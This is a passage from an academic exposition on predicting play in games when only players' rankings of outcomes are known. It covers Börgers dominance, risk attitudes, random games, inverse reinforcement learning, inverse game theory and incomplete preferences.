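As in the game we solved with full information, each deletion requires a further layer of belief about rationality. Row also has to know Column's ranking before we can delete D, and Column has to know Row's before we can delete L. The full procedure assumes common belief in rationality and in the rankings, but nothing about how strongly anyone prefers one outcome to another. Even knowing the rankings is a strong assumption. In *Golden Balls*, Steven can't use this procedure to predict what Sarah will do unless he knows whether she is fair-minded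 or cares only about money.

Börgers proved that these assumptions lead to exactly this repeated deletion. Epstein (1997) generalized the result in *Preference, Rationalizability and Equilibrium*. The analyst specifies a class of preferences that each player might have, and in each round deletes the strategies that are not best under any of them. Epstein showed that the surviving combinations are exactly those consistent with common knowledge that both players are rational and have preferences in the class. The standard theory fixes each player's utility function and allows any belief, while Börgers's version also allows any utility function that respects the ranking. Guarino extends results for one-move games, which he credits to Börgers and Lo (2000), to games with several moves. Conitzer calls games described by rankings alone ordinal games, and cites Bonanno (2008) and Gafarov and Salcedo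 (2015) among earlier work on them.

The order of deletion does not affect the result. Suppose a strategy s of Row's is never a best reply, whatever Row believes and whichever consistent utility function Row has. If we first delete some of Column's strategies, we only narrow the set of beliefs Row can hold, so s cannot become a best reply. If we first delete another of Row's strategies that is also never a best reply, s still cannot become one, because the best strategy for each utility function and belief is still available. With repeated deletion of weakly dominated strategies, the order can change the result. Epstein criticises that procedure for this, since any procedure that his theorem justifies is independent of order.

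The prediction doesn't depend on expected utility either. People's choices between lotteries sometimes violate expected-utility theory, as in the Allais paradox. Epstein shows that the same strategies survive if Row still has probabilistic beliefs and still prefers a lottery to any other that it stochastically dominates. If t weakly dominates s on the columns that Row thinks possible, the lottery from t stochastically dominates the lottery from s, so she will not choose s. Epstein also considers players who may not think in probabilities and who reject a strategy only if a pure strategy strictly dominates it, meaning that it does better against every column. In a game without ties, this eliminates the same strategies.

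The procedure does depend on players being certain that their opponents won't make mistakes. In the game above, suppose Row's utility is 999 for her favourite outcome, (D,R), 1 for (U,L) and 0 for her worst outcomes. If she gives R any probability above one in a thousand, D has a higher expected utility than U. The strength of her preference for (D,R) is irrelevant only because she is sure that Column won't make a mistake. Epstein acknowledges the criticism that completely disregarding irrational play often leads to inaccurate predictions.

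### Ignorance of the analyst and ignorance of the players

If an analyst knows only two players' rankings, the analyst's prediction is the same whether the players know each other's utility functions in full or only each other's rankings. Players who know the utility functions can delete more strategies, but the analyst doesn't know which extra ones they delete.

If the players know each other's utility functions, the analyst can exclude only the strategies that are rationalizable for no pair of utility functions consistent with the rankings. If they know only the rankings, the analyst excludes the strategies that repeated Börgers deletion removes. We need to show that these are the same strategies.

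Suppose the players know each other's utility functions, which can be any consistent pair. A strategy that survives the first round of ordinary deletion is a best reply to some belief, so by Börgers's theorem it also survives the first round of Börgers deletion. A strategy that survives the second round is a best reply to a belief about strategies that survived the first. Those strategies also survived the first round of Börgers deletion, so the theorem applies again. The same argument covers each later round, so every rationalizable strategy survives repeated Börgers deletion.

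For the converse, we use the very risk-averse utility function from the proof of Börgers's theorem, in which an outcome of rank r has utility −ε^r. For each player, we set ε to 1 divided by the number of strategies the opponent has (or to 1/2 if the opponent has only one). In that proof, the belief depended on the strategy being justified and on the set of columns, but the utility function depended only on ε. One function per player therefore justifies every strategy that survives the first round of Börgers deletion. The same function works in every later round, because the proof requires only that ε be at most 1 divided by the number of columns, and that number can only fall.

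So if the players have these two utility functions and know it, ordinary deletion removes the same strategies as Börgers deletion in every round. Any strategy that survives Börgers deletion is therefore rationalizable for at least one consistent pair of utility functions. The same pair works for all the surviving strategies, so the analyst can't exclude any combination of them. With more than two players, the argument still works if each player may believe that the other players' choices are correlated.

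Risk-averse players have so many rationalizable strategies because risk aversion makes it harder for a mixture to dominate a pure strategy. Against a given column, a pure strategy gives a sure outcome and a mixture gives a lottery. If a risk-averse player prefers the lottery, so does a less risk-averse one. So a mixture that strictly dominates a pure strategy s for the more risk-averse player also strictly dominates it for the less risk-averse one. *The comparative statics of dominance* applies this reasoning round by round and concludes that when every player becomes more risk-averse, the set of rationalizable combinations grows or stays the same. It credits Weinstein (2016) and Battigalli and colleagues (2016) with the underlying result about strict dominance.

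In the running example, where Row gets x from her safe option B, none of her strategies is Börgers-dominated, as shown above. Column's best reply is L against T or M and R against B, so we can't delete either of his strategies. All six combinations therefore survive, whereas only (T,L) survives when both players and the analyst know that x is 1/3. The construction in the proof gives Row's middle outcome a utility of 2/3, which is above the 1/2 at which B becomes a best reply.

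An analyst who knows that x is 1/3 can exclude B. But Column can't exclude B if he knows only Row's ranking, so he may play R, and Row may anticipate this and play M. The number of combinations the analyst can't exclude therefore depends on who knows x.

| Who knows that x is 1/3 | Combinations left |
|---|---|
| Row, Column and the analyst | 1 |
| Row and the analyst | 4 |
| Row and Column | 6 |
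| Row only | 6 |

Column's ignorance makes no difference when the analyst doesn't know x either, as in the last two rows. It matters a great deal to an analyst who does know x. (These counts assume private values, meaning that a player's utility doesn't depend on anything that only the other player knows.)

### When small differences in utility matter

In an example by Epstein, Row's strategy M gives him δ more utility than T and 1 less than B when Column plays L. When Column plays R, M gives 1 less than T and δ more than B. Column's best reply is L if he expects M and R if he expects T or B. If the players know these utilities and δ is less than 1, playing T and B with probability 1/2 each gives Row (1 − δ)/2 more expected utility than M, whether Column plays L or R. Once M is deleted, Column plays R and Row plays T, so (T,R) is the only prediction.

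If the players know only each other's rankings, M and all six combinations survive whenever δ is above 0. The advantage of M over T or B might be only 0.01, but a player who knows only Row's ranking can't tell how small it is. If δ is exactly 0, the ranking shows that M ties with T against L and with B against R. M is then Börgers-dominated, and (T,R) is again the only prediction.

Conitzer gives two games in which each player's ranking of the outcomes is the same, but Player 1's utilities differ by up to 0.1. All nine combinations of strategies survive in one game, while only (Bottom, Right) survives in the other. Players who are mistaken about these small differences can end up at (Top, Right), the worst outcome for both.

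We cannot delete any strategy if we know only the rankings. Bottom is Player 1's best choice against Left and against Right, and Middle is her best choice against Center. Top is not best against any single column. But Middle is worse than Top against Left, and Bottom is worse than Top against Center, so neither weakly dominates Top on the set {Left, Center}. Player 2 does best with Left or Center against Top, and with Right against Middle or Bottom. So all nine combinations survive, including (Top, Right). Players who know only each other's rankings can therefore play (Top, Right) even if both are rational and neither has an unusual attitude to risk.

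Conitzer suggests that someone looking only at the rankings would focus on (Bottom, Right), the only pair of pure strategies in which each player's choice is best against the other's. Players who could agree on this pair in advance would avoid the worst outcome. But common belief in rationality doesn't give either player a reason to expect that pair.

### Replacing common belief in rationality

The predictions so far assume common belief in rationality. In *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) derive rationalizability without this assumption for two-player games with known utilities. They consider rules that select a set of plausible strategies for each player in the original game and in every smaller game formed by removing strategies. In each game, every plausible strategy must be a best reply to some belief. Plausible strategies must also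 remain plausible when we remove implausible ones, a condition they call inheritance.

In the running example with x = 1/3, B is not a best reply to any belief, so no such rule can select it. Suppose a rule selected R in the full game. By inheritance, R would have to remain plausible after we removed B. But L is then better than R against both remaining rows, so R is not a best reply to any belief, and the rule cannot have selected it. The same argument excludes M once we remove both B and R. We never need to assume that Column believes Row is rational.

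Brandl and Brandt prove that the rationalizable strategies are the largest sets that any such rule can select. They assume known utilities, but the result also holds for rankings. With the very risk-averse utility functions from the proof above, a strategy in any of the smaller games is a best reply to some belief exactly when it is not Börgers-dominated in that game. Applied to these functions, their theorem implies that the strategies that survive repeated Börgers deletion are the largest sets consistent with inheritance and with never selecting a Börgers-dominated strategy.

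Inheritance is also a substantial assumption. Column might consider R plausible in the full game as a precaution against Row's playing B by mistake. Once B is eliminated, he has no reason to play R, so his judgement violates inheritance. Brandl and Brandt's interpretation also requires the players to share an understanding that judgements of plausibility persist as inheritance requires. This single shared principle replaces the endless chain of beliefs about rationality.

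The authors get a much sharper prediction by requiring a single belief to justify all of a player's plausible strategies. In almost all two-player games, a rule that satisfies this condition and inheritance can select only the strategies that the players use with positive probability in some Nash equilibrium. But there may be several such rules, and some games have none.

### How often rankings are enough

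If we ignore strength of preference, there are only finitely many games of each size. In *Classification of Two-Person Ordinal Bimatrix Games*, Bárány, Lee and Shubik cite a list of 78 strategically different games with two strategies per player and no ties. Larger games are too numerous to list, but we can study games drawn at random.

Suppose each player ranks the outcomes in a random order without ties. Börgers dominance is then the same as strict dominance by a pure strategy. A given strategy is better than another against any one of the opponent's strategies with probability 1/2, so it is better against all n of them with probability 2^(−n). In a 10×10 game, each player has 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of strategies, and on average the first strategy dominates the second in 90/1,024, or about 0.09, of these pairs per player.

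| Strategies per player | Ordered pairs | Chance for each pair | Average number of dominating pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 1/8 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 20 | 1/32 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 90 | 1/1,024 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 380 | 1/1,048,576 | 0.0004 |

The chance that a player has at least one pair of strategies in which one dominates the other is at most the average number of such pairs. So in at least 82% of random 10×10 games, neither player has a dominated strategy, and the rankings don't rule out any strategies.

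We can predict more when one player has far fewer strategies than the other. In *Dominance Solvability in Random Games*, Alon, Rudov and Yariv analyse the case in which Row has two strategies and Column has n. If we list Column's strategies from best to worst against Row's first strategy, the strategy in place j is undominated when it is better against Row's second strategy than all the strategies above it. This happens with probability 1/j, so the average number of undominated strategies is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. That is about 2.9 when Column has 10 strategies and 5.2 when he has 100, so we can usually exclude most of them.

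Row's choice is harder to predict. If Column has k strategies left, the chance that one of Row's two strategies is better against all of them is 2^(1−k). Averaging this over the possible values of k gives the probability that repeated deletion leaves a single combination of strategies. This probability is 75% when Column starts with two strategies, 35% when he starts with ten, and close to 2/√(πn) when he starts with a large number n.

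Column's advantage disappears quickly as Row gains strategies. If Column has 1,000 strategies and Row has two, only about 7.5 of Column's are undominated on average. If Row has 20, more than 99.9% of Column's are undominated on average, because each of the other 999 has only a 2^(−20) chance of dominating a given strategy.

When both players have the same number of strategies, and each has at least seven, the chance of a single prediction is below 5%. In the rare 10×10 games that have one, the simulations in *Dominance Solvability in Random Games* take more than seven rounds of elimination on average to find it. The players would need a long chain of beliefs about each other to follow the same reasoning.

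Real economic games are not random. In auctions, voting and competition between firms, economists have found games that they can solve by repeated deletion. Designers of markets and voting procedures also create such games on purpose, because they seem simple to play. We can therefore infer little about cases like these from the low frequency of solvable games in a random sample.

To test whether structure matters more generally, Alon and his co-authors examined 86 symmetric 3×3 games from six sets of laboratory experiments. Repeated deletion gave a single prediction less often in these games than in random games of the same size, and left more strategies on average. They also simulated random games with particular structures, such as symmetric games, games in which the players have identical interests and games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Most of these structures made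 a single prediction even less likely. The exception was games with strategic complementarities, in which a player's best reply never falls when the other player chooses a higher strategy. For example, a firm might raise its price because a competitor does. Even in these games, the chance of a single prediction was below 2% with eight strategies per player.

These results weaken the objection but don't remove it. Each simulated class imposes one or two regularities and randomizes everything else, while an actual market may have many regularities. Experimenters may also choose games for the laboratory because theory doesn't settle how people should play them. An analyst with a particular game in mind should run the deletion on that game rather than rely on these frequencies.

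Knowing the players' utility functions would help only up to a point. A strategy is called point-rationalizable if it survives repeated deletion when players may hold only beliefs that are certain of a single opposing strategy. Finding the best reply to such a belief requires only a ranking, so point-rationalizable strategies are rationalizable for every utility function consistent with the rankings. Pei and Takahashi (2019), in *Rationalizable strategies in random games*, found that a large random symmetric game with n strategies per player typically has on the order of √n of them. In such a game, an analyst who knows only the rankings can exclude almost none of the n strategies, and one who also knows the utility functions still cannot exclude any of the point-rationalizable ones.

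## How knowledge of risk attitudes and past choices narrows the prediction

Strategies that repeated Börgers deletion removes are not rationalizable for any utility functions consistent with the players' rankings, while point-rationalizable strategies are rationalizable for all of them. Whether any other strategy is rationalizable depends on which of these utility functions the players have, so the analyst needs more information, such as the players' attitudes to risk or their past choices.

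In the running example, Row's safe option B, with utility x, is a best reply to some belief exactly when x is at least 1/2. The analyst therefore only needs to know whether x meets this threshold.

### More and less risk aversion

Weinstein (2016), in *The Effect of Changes in Risk Attitude on Strategic Behavior*, applies an increasing function to players' utilities, which changes how they compare lotteries but keeps their rankings of sure outcomes fixed. Concave functions, whose slope never rises, make players more risk-averse and can only enlarge the rationalizable set, as the previous section explained. Convex functions, whose slope never falls, make players less risk-averse and can only shrink the set. The set reaches an upper bound when players are extremely risk-averse and a lower bound when they are extremely risk-loving, and an elimination procedure finds each bound.

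Repeated Börgers deletion gives the upper bound, because a single extremely risk-averse utility function for each player makes every surviving strategy rationalizable. To find the lower bound, we repeatedly delete every strategy that is not a best response to any single surviving strategy of the opponent, which leaves the point-rationalizable strategies.

To see why, suppose Row has m strategies, and give an outcome of rank r the utility M^r, where M is larger than m. Let s be a strategy that is not best against any column, so in every column some other strategy gives an outcome of higher rank. If Row chooses each strategy with probability 1/m, then against a column where s gives her M^r, she has at least a 1/m chance of getting M^(r+1) or more. That chance alone adds more than M^r to her expected utility, so the mixture strictly dominates s. The same M works in later rounds, when Row has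 fewer strategies left. The point-rationalizable strategies survive, as they do under every consistent utility function.

In the running example, Row has three strategies, so we can set M to 4. Her outcomes then have utilities 4, 16 and 64. Rescaling these to run from 0 to 1 gives x = 12/60, or 0.2.

| | Strategies deleted in each round | Combinations left in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| **Upper bound (extreme risk aversion)** | Börgers-dominated strategies | 6 |
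| **Lower bound (extreme risk love)** | Strategies that are not best against any single surviving strategy | 1 |

Conitzer's two games also reach the two bounds, so knowing Player 1's utilities to within 0.1 would not help an analyst who couldn't tell which one the players were playing.

When Row's ranking has three ranks, x alone measures her risk aversion, and a higher x means she is more risk averse. Raising x can add strategies to the set of best replies to some belief, but it never removes any. Each strategy therefore has a single threshold, and it is a best reply to some belief whenever x is at or above that threshold. The threshold for B is 1/2, while T and M are best replies to some belief at every x.

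With four ranked outcomes, two players who rank them the same way may not be comparable in risk aversion. Suppose that, from worst to best, the outcomes have utilities 0, 0.5, 0.6 and 1 for Ann, and 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1 for Beth. Among the three worst outcomes, Ann is more risk-averse, because her utility rises by 0.5 and then 0.1, while Beth's rises by 0.4 and then 0.3. Among the three best, Beth is more risk-averse, because her utility rises by 0.3 each time, while Ann's rises by 0.1 and then 0.4. We therefore can't use Weinstein's result to tell which of them has more rationalizable strategies.

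*The comparative statics of dominance* shows that, apart from some degenerate cases, only concave functions enlarge the undominated set in every game. The proof uses a game like the running example, with the payoff from B exactly halfway between the best and the worst. If an increasing function is not concave, we can choose the best and worst payoffs so that, after the transformation, the payoff from B is less than halfway between them. An equal mixture of T and M then strictly dominates B.

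The same article considers an agent with an outside option that the analyst doesn't know about. For example, a student who can replace a poor grade by taking another exam has less to fear from a risky project. Gaining such an option has the same effect on behaviour as becoming less risk-averse. An analyst who overlooks it may keep too many strategies but will not wrongly exclude any. A hidden outside option therefore cannot explain why someone chose a dominated strategy.

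According to *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025), if a sequence of actions cannot be rationalized for an agent with a given utility function, it cannot be rationalized for a less risk-averse agent either.

When outcomes are sums of money, an analyst may be willing to assume that Row is risk-averse in the ordinary sense, meaning that she never prefers a gamble to receiving its average value for certain. Under this assumption, if her outcomes are $0, $40 and $100, x is at least 0.4, which does not settle whether B is a best reply to some belief. If the middle outcome is $50, x is at least 0.5 and B is a best reply to some belief. With grades or other outcomes that cannot be averaged, the analyst can only compare Row's risk aversion with someone else's.

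### Games in which risk attitudes don't matter

In some games the upper and lower bounds coincide, so no information about risk attitudes can improve the prediction. *Nice Games* (Battigalli, 2026) identifies such games using quasi-concavity. A player's payoff is quasi-concave if an option between two others never gives a lower payoff than the worse of the two. Any increasing transformation of the payoffs preserves this property.

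Suppose several firms each choose how much to produce, and the market price falls steadily as total output rises. A firm alone in the market would produce q. Every unit its rivals produce lowers its best output by half a unit, until that reaches zero. For any given total output of the rivals, the firm's profit falls as its own output moves further from the best level in either direction.

No firm should produce more than q, because producing q earns a higher profit whatever its rivals do. If the rivals can produce enough to drive the firm out of the market, every output from 0 to q is best against some total they might produce. Each output is therefore either best against a known total or strictly dominated by another output, so risk attitudes make no difference.

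With two firms, we first delete all outputs above q. A firm whose rival produces at most q should produce at least q/2, so we delete all lower outputs. A firm whose rival produces at least q/2 should produce at most 3q/4, and so on. The process converges on 2q/3 for each firm. With three firms, the deletion stops after the first round, because if both rivals produce q, a firm's best output is 0. Every output from 0 to q remains, no matter how much the analyst knows about the firms' attitudes to risk.

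### One observed choice

Suppose that before playing the running example, Row chooses between her middle outcome for certain and a lottery with an even chance of her best and worst outcomes. The lottery has an expected utility of 1/2. If she takes the middle outcome, x is at least 1/2 and all six combinations remain possible. If she takes the lottery, x is at most 1/2, and B is excluded unless she was indifferent.

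How much the analyst can then predict depends on who saw her choose. In the table, x is 1/3, so she takes the lottery, and nobody else has any other information about x. An analyst who saw the choice also knows whether Column saw it.

| Who saw Row take the lottery | Combinations the analyst can't exclude |
|---|---|
| Nobody else | 6 |
| The analyst | 4 |
| The analyst and Column, but Row thinks Column didn't | 2 |
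| The analyst and Column, openly | 1 |

We found the counts of 6, 4 and 1 in the previous section. The count of 2 arises when Column watches in secret. He knows that Row won't play B, so he plays L. Row thinks he may still play R, so she may choose either T or M.

Row might also choose the lottery to mislead Column. If x is 0.6, choosing the lottery lowers her expected utility by 0.1. But if Column concludes that she won't play B, he will play L, and she can then play T and get her best outcome, worth 1 instead of the 0.6 that B guarantees. A choice is therefore better evidence of her utilities if she didn't expect Column to learn of it.

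### Choices as inequalities

Suppose an agent chooses a lottery that gives outcome i with probability pᵢ over one that gives it with probability qᵢ. If uᵢ is the agent's utility for outcome i, the choice shows that

Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ) uᵢ ≥ 0.

Because the analyst knows the probabilities, each past choice gives a linear inequality in the unknown utilities, as Susan's choice did in the first section. With four ranks, the consistent utility functions fill a triangle, and each informative choice cuts off part of it along a straight line.

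Several choices together can imply a prediction that none of them implies alone. Let the four outcomes have utilities 0, y, z and 1, and suppose the agent has made two choices:

- The agent preferred a 30% chance of the best outcome, and otherwise the worst, to the second-worst for certain. So y is at most 0.3.
- The agent preferred the second-best outcome for certain to an even chance of the best and the second-worst. So z is at least 0.5 + 0.5y.

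We can now predict that the agent will prefer an even chance of the second-best and the worst outcome to getting the second-worst for certain. The lottery's expected utility is 0.5z, which is at least 0.25 + 0.25y. That is more than y whenever y is below 1/3, and we know that y is at most 0.3. The prediction could fail if we didn't know both past choices, since y could be 0.9 and z 0.96 without the first, or y could be 0.3 and z 0.4 without the second.

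In general, an analyst can look for multiples of the known inequalities that add up to the one in question. *How to Make an Action Attractive* (Pease and Whitmeyer, 2026) uses a theorem of this kind, which Peter Fishburn published in 1975, to determine when a preference for one lottery over another carries over to a modified lottery. Suppose a student prefers the risky project, with an even chance of an A or a C, to the safe project, which is sure to earn a B. A new project earns an A with probability 25%, a B with 50% and a C with 25%. The student must also prefer this project to the safe one, because it is an even mixture of the safe and risky projects. This holds even though the new project doesn't stochastically dominate the risky one, since it offers a lower chance of an A.

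These predictions assume that the same utility function governs the past choice and the new one. Suppose the student finds an A as good as $1,000, a B as good as $300 and a C as good as $0. An expected-utility maximiser must then treat risks over grades like risks over the matching sums. *Pure Risk* (2026) shows that someone with different attitudes to these two kinds of risk violates the independence axiom, the condition that replacing a prize in a lottery with an equally good one leaves the lottery equally good. If people are more cautious about grades than about money, an analyst who uses their choices between money gambles to predict which project they will take may be wrong.

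Guarino mentions another problem with inferences from lotteries to games, which is that a player in a game may care about what the other players receive. The analyst then has to know how Row ranks the game's full outcomes, including Column's share, before using her choices between private gambles to estimate her utilities.

Some other departures from expected utility weaken predictions less. In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, people value gains and losses relative to a reference point and give small probabilities too much weight. They may therefore choose a stochastically dominated lottery. But *Non-cooperative games with prospect theory players and dominated strategies* (Metzger and Rieger, 2018) applies the theory to games and finds that players never choose a strategy that another pure strategy strictly dominates.

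Row's strategies all face the same columns with the same probabilities, so if she gives column L too much weight, she does so for T, M and B alike. With a fixed reference point, she therefore chooses like an expected-utility maximiser with a different belief about Column. If she picks a strategy that a mixture dominates in money terms, some risk-averse expected-utility maximiser would pick it too. This argument doesn't cover the later, cumulative version of prospect theory, where a column's weight also depends on how the strategy's outcome there compares with its other outcomes.

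### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Often the analyst has only a record of what an agent did. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers try to infer an agent's rewards from such records. In the standard model, the agent picks an action in each state and receives a reward. The current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state. An optimal policy maximises the expected sum of rewards, where a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, for some discount factor γ below 1.

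*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, describes all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal, assuming the analyst knows the probabilities of moving between states. These functions must satisfy a set of linear inequalities, which ensure that the agent couldn't gain in any state by switching to another action. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies them because it makes every policy optimal, so the policy alone never identifies a single reward function.

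Three kinds of change to the rewards leave the agent's ranking of policies as it was:

- Multiplying every reward by the same positive number only changes the unit.
- We can choose any function Φ of the states and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole path, everything added cancels out except −Φ of the starting state, which the agent cannot affect. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this change, called potential shaping, is safe.
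- We can shift reward between the states an action might lead to, as long as the action's expected reward stays the same.

Joar Skalse and colleagues analysed these transformations in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023) and worked out how much of the reward function different kinds of behavioural data leave undetermined. An analyst who sees only an optimal policy faces even more ambiguity. For instance, lowering the reward for an action that the agent never takes would not change what it does.

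Potential shaping does not change the predicted behaviour in a new environment with the same discount factor, because the added terms cancel whatever the probabilities are. Shifting reward between possible next states, however, can lead to badly wrong predictions. For example, a student might choose a risky project with a 50% chance of an A and a 50% chance of a C over a safe project worth 0.4. One reward function gives 1 for an A and 0 for a C, and another gives 0 for an A and 1 for a C. Both fit the choice, because the risky project is worth 0.5 under each. If the chance of an A rises to 90%, the risky project is worth 0.9 under the first function, so the student still chooses it, but only 0.1 under the second, so the student switches to the safe project.

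An analyst who knows that students prefer an A to a C can dismiss the second reward function, but may still be unable to predict what happens when the odds change. At even odds, a student chooses the risky project whether the utility of a B is 0.1 or 0.4. If the chance of an A falls to 30%, a student for whom a B is worth 0.4 switches to the safe project, while one for whom it is worth 0.1 still chooses the risky one. The analyst can learn more by watching the same student choose at many odds, because the chance of an A at which the student switches equals the utility of a B. This amounts to Bonanno's method for measuring utilities.

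Some methods get more information from past choices by assuming that an agent is less likely to make a mistake the more expected utility it would lose. In a common version, the logarithm of the odds of choosing one option over another is proportional to the difference in their expected utilities. Suppose someone picks the better option 73% of the time in one decision and 88% of the time in another. The log odds are about 1 and 2, so the difference in expected utility is about twice as large in the second decision. These estimates depend heavily on the assumption about mistakes. If someone chooses inconsistently because they are tired or distracted, the method may underestimate the strength of their preferences.

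### Inferring utilities from play

Inverse game theory applies the same idea to games. The analyst now has to allow for the players' beliefs, which are usually hidden. In the running example, the combination of strategies that the analyst sees may reveal something about x, depending on what the players know:

- If Row plays B, then x is at least 1/2.
- If Row plays M or Column plays R, then x is at least 1/2 provided that both players know x and there is common belief in rationality. If Column doesn't know x, these choices reveal nothing about it.
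- If Row plays T and Column plays L, the analyst learns nothing about x, since both strategies are rationalizable for every value.

Knowing Row's belief makes her choices more informative. Suppose she knows that her opponent is drawn from a large population in which 60% choose L. T then has an expected utility of 0.6, M has 0.4 and B has x. So x is at most 0.6 if she plays T and at least 0.6 if she plays B.

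In *Inverse Game Theory* (2015), Volodymyr Kuleshov and Okke Schrijvers infer utilities from observed play, assuming the play is in equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain on average by replacing one strategy with another. The observed frequencies replace the hidden beliefs, and the conditions on the utilities are again linear. Giving every outcome the same utility satisfies all these conditions, just as setting every reward to zero does in inverse reinforcement learning.

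Choices in a game can also leave it unclear what each player wants the other to do. If we add 2 to all of Row's utilities in column R, her best replies don't change, since she gets the extra 2 whatever she does. But she would now much prefer Column to play R. This preference makes no difference while they choose separately, but it might determine what she did if she could pay Column to change his strategy. An analyst who had seen only her play in the original game couldn't predict what she would do then. Knowing her ranking of the outcomes removes this ambiguity. Her best outcomes, (T,L) and (M,R), are in different columns and she is indifferent between them, so any amount we add to column R has to be added to column L as well.

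### Making an option more attractive

An analyst may want to change what people choose as well as predict it. *How to Make an Action Attractive* describes a policymaker who wants more smokers to try to quit but doesn't know how likely each smoker thinks success is or how each feels about risk. The policymaker can change the payoffs from successful and failed attempts.

*Playing it Safe* (2023), an earlier paper by the same authors, examines which of two existing options gains when people become more risk-averse. It calls one option safer than another if anyone who would choose it would still choose it after becoming more risk-averse, given the same beliefs and whatever their initial utility function. In the running example, B is safer than T. B gives the middle outcome where T gives the worst, but also where T gives the best, and a more risk-averse player cares relatively more about the difference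 between the worst and middle outcomes. Risk aversion doesn't affect the choice between T and M, because each gives the best outcome where the other gives the worst, so their advantages are the same size. We can make both comparisons knowing only how the player ranks the outcomes.

Pease and Whitmeyer look for changes to option a that would never make someone who prefers a to option b switch to b. They assume that neither option dominates the other and that more money is always better. If the policymaker knows only that the person prefers a to b, a change is safe only if the new version dominates a or b, meaning that it pays at least as much as that option in every state. The new version must also pay more than b in every state where a did.

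Assuming that people are risk-averse allows more changes. The new version must still pay more than b in every state where a did, but otherwise it only has to pay at least as much in every state as some weighted average of a and b. Suppose trying to quit (a) is worth $100 to a smoker who succeeds and −$40 to one who fails, and not trying (b) is worth $0. The policymaker could take $25 from those who succeed and give $10 to those who fail. The new payoffs, $75 and −$30, are three quarters of the old ones, so they are a weighted average of a and b, with weights 3/4 and 1/4.

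Every risk-averse smoker who would have tried to quit before will still try under the changed scheme. A smoker who prefers trying to not trying also prefers a gamble that lets them try with probability 3/4, and otherwise gives them $0, to not trying. This gamble pays $75 on average if quitting would succeed and costs $30 on average if it would fail. A risk-averse smoker would rather have the average in each case, which is exactly what the changed scheme gives, than take the gamble.

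Paying an extra $30 for success and charging an extra $10 for failure attracts some confident smokers but drives away others who would have tried to quit. The payoffs become $130 and −$50, so a risk-neutral smoker now tries if the chance of success is above 28%, compared with 29% before. For a smoker who minds each dollar lost beyond $40 ten times as much as any other dollar, the failure payoff falls from −40 to −140 in utility. This smoker would also have tried before at any chance above 29%, but now needs a chance above 52%. The change may still be worthwhile if the policymaker's only aim is to increase the number who try.

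When b is the riskier option, a safe change to option a may have to increase its risk. Suppose a pays $40 for certain, while b pays $100 in one state and nothing in the other. Averaging the two equally gives an option that pays $70 in the first state and $20 in the second. Every risk-averse person who prefers the certain $40 to b will also prefer this option to b, whatever probabilities they assign to the two states. The certain $40 has no risk to remove, so the only way to improve it without paying more in every state is to pay more in one state and less in the other.

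Pease and Whitmeyer note that their theorem also holds if the policymaker knows only that people are at least as risk-averse as someone with a given utility function. The payoffs are then that person's utilities instead of sums of money. This version applies to grades and other outcomes with no monetary value, provided the policymaker can find someone to serve as the benchmark.

Comparing an option with several alternatives is harder, because the strongest competitor can depend on risk aversion. Pease and Whitmeyer's example uses the payoffs of the running example, with 0.4 for the safe option. A risk-neutral person never chooses that option. Someone whose utility is the square root of the payoff values it at about 0.63 and prefers it when the two states are about equally likely. If a change passes the test against each alternative separately, it is safe against all of them together. Pease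 and Whitmeyer prove that a change must pass every test to be safe if each option is the only best one in some state and risk aversion never changes which options are worth considering. Neither condition holds in their three-option example.

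## Incomplete preferences and incomplete information compared

So far, we have assumed that the agent has one utility function and used a set of utility functions to represent our ignorance of it. The set contains every function that fits what we know. A set can also describe an agent who cannot compare some options. Such an agent prefers one lottery to another only if every utility function in the set gives the first a higher expected utility. De Magistris (2022), in *Essays in economic theory*, gives the example of a committee that prefers one option to another only if all its members do.

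We call an agent with incomplete preferences undecided. An undecided agent may choose options that an agent with a single hidden utility function never would, even when the set of utility functions is the same for both.

### An option that is undominated but never best

Suppose the best outcome has utility 1, the worst has 0, and the middle one has x, which could be anything in between. The agent has three options.

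| Option | Chance of best | Chance of middle | Chance of worst | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.5 |
| **C** | 0% | 100% | 0% | x |
| **s** | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0.2 + 0.4x |

Like the student's third project, s is undominated but not potentially optimal. It is better than A only if x is above 3/4, and better than C only if x is below 1/3, so it is never better than both. An agent with a hidden utility function therefore never chooses s, but an undecided agent might, because it prefers no single option to s.

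Imagine a committee with two members, one with x = 0.2 and the other with x = 0.9.

| | A | C | s | Coin toss between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Member with x = 0.2** | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| **Member with x = 0.9** | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

If s is the status quo, one member would vote to replace it with A and the other with C. Neither proposal would be unanimous, so the committee would keep s, which neither member would choose alone. But both would vote for tossing a coin between A and C, because the coin toss has an expected utility of 0.25 + 0.5x, which is 0.05 + 0.1x more than s for every x.

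The difference between the two kinds of agent disappears if mixtures count as options, at least when the set of utility functions is convex and compact. This follows from Cheng and Börgers's theorem if we fix the agent's belief and let only the utility function vary. If every utility function makes some option better than s, then some mixture is better than s under all of them. De Magistris states the equivalence without requiring mixtures to be available, but his proof considers only options that no mixture beats. The equivalence fails when the agent can choose only A, C or s.

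No expected-utility maximiser could rank s first, although a complete ranking of lotteries can. By the independence axiom, an expected-utility maximiser who prefers s to A and s to C must also prefer s to a coin toss between A and C. But the coin toss gives a better chance of the best outcome (25% against 20%) and of at least the middle one (75% against 60%), so an expected-utility maximiser must prefer the coin toss to s.

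In a game where we know only how the players rank the outcomes, the difference disappears even without mixtures, provided each combination of strategies leads to a sure outcome. If a strategy is Börgers-dominated, then whatever the player believes, some other strategy has a higher expected utility under every consistent utility function, so an undecided player would reject it too. If a strategy is not Börgers-dominated, it is best for some consistent utility function and some belief. An undecided player with that belief doesn't prefer any other strategy to it, because no other strategy has a higher expected utility under that utility function.

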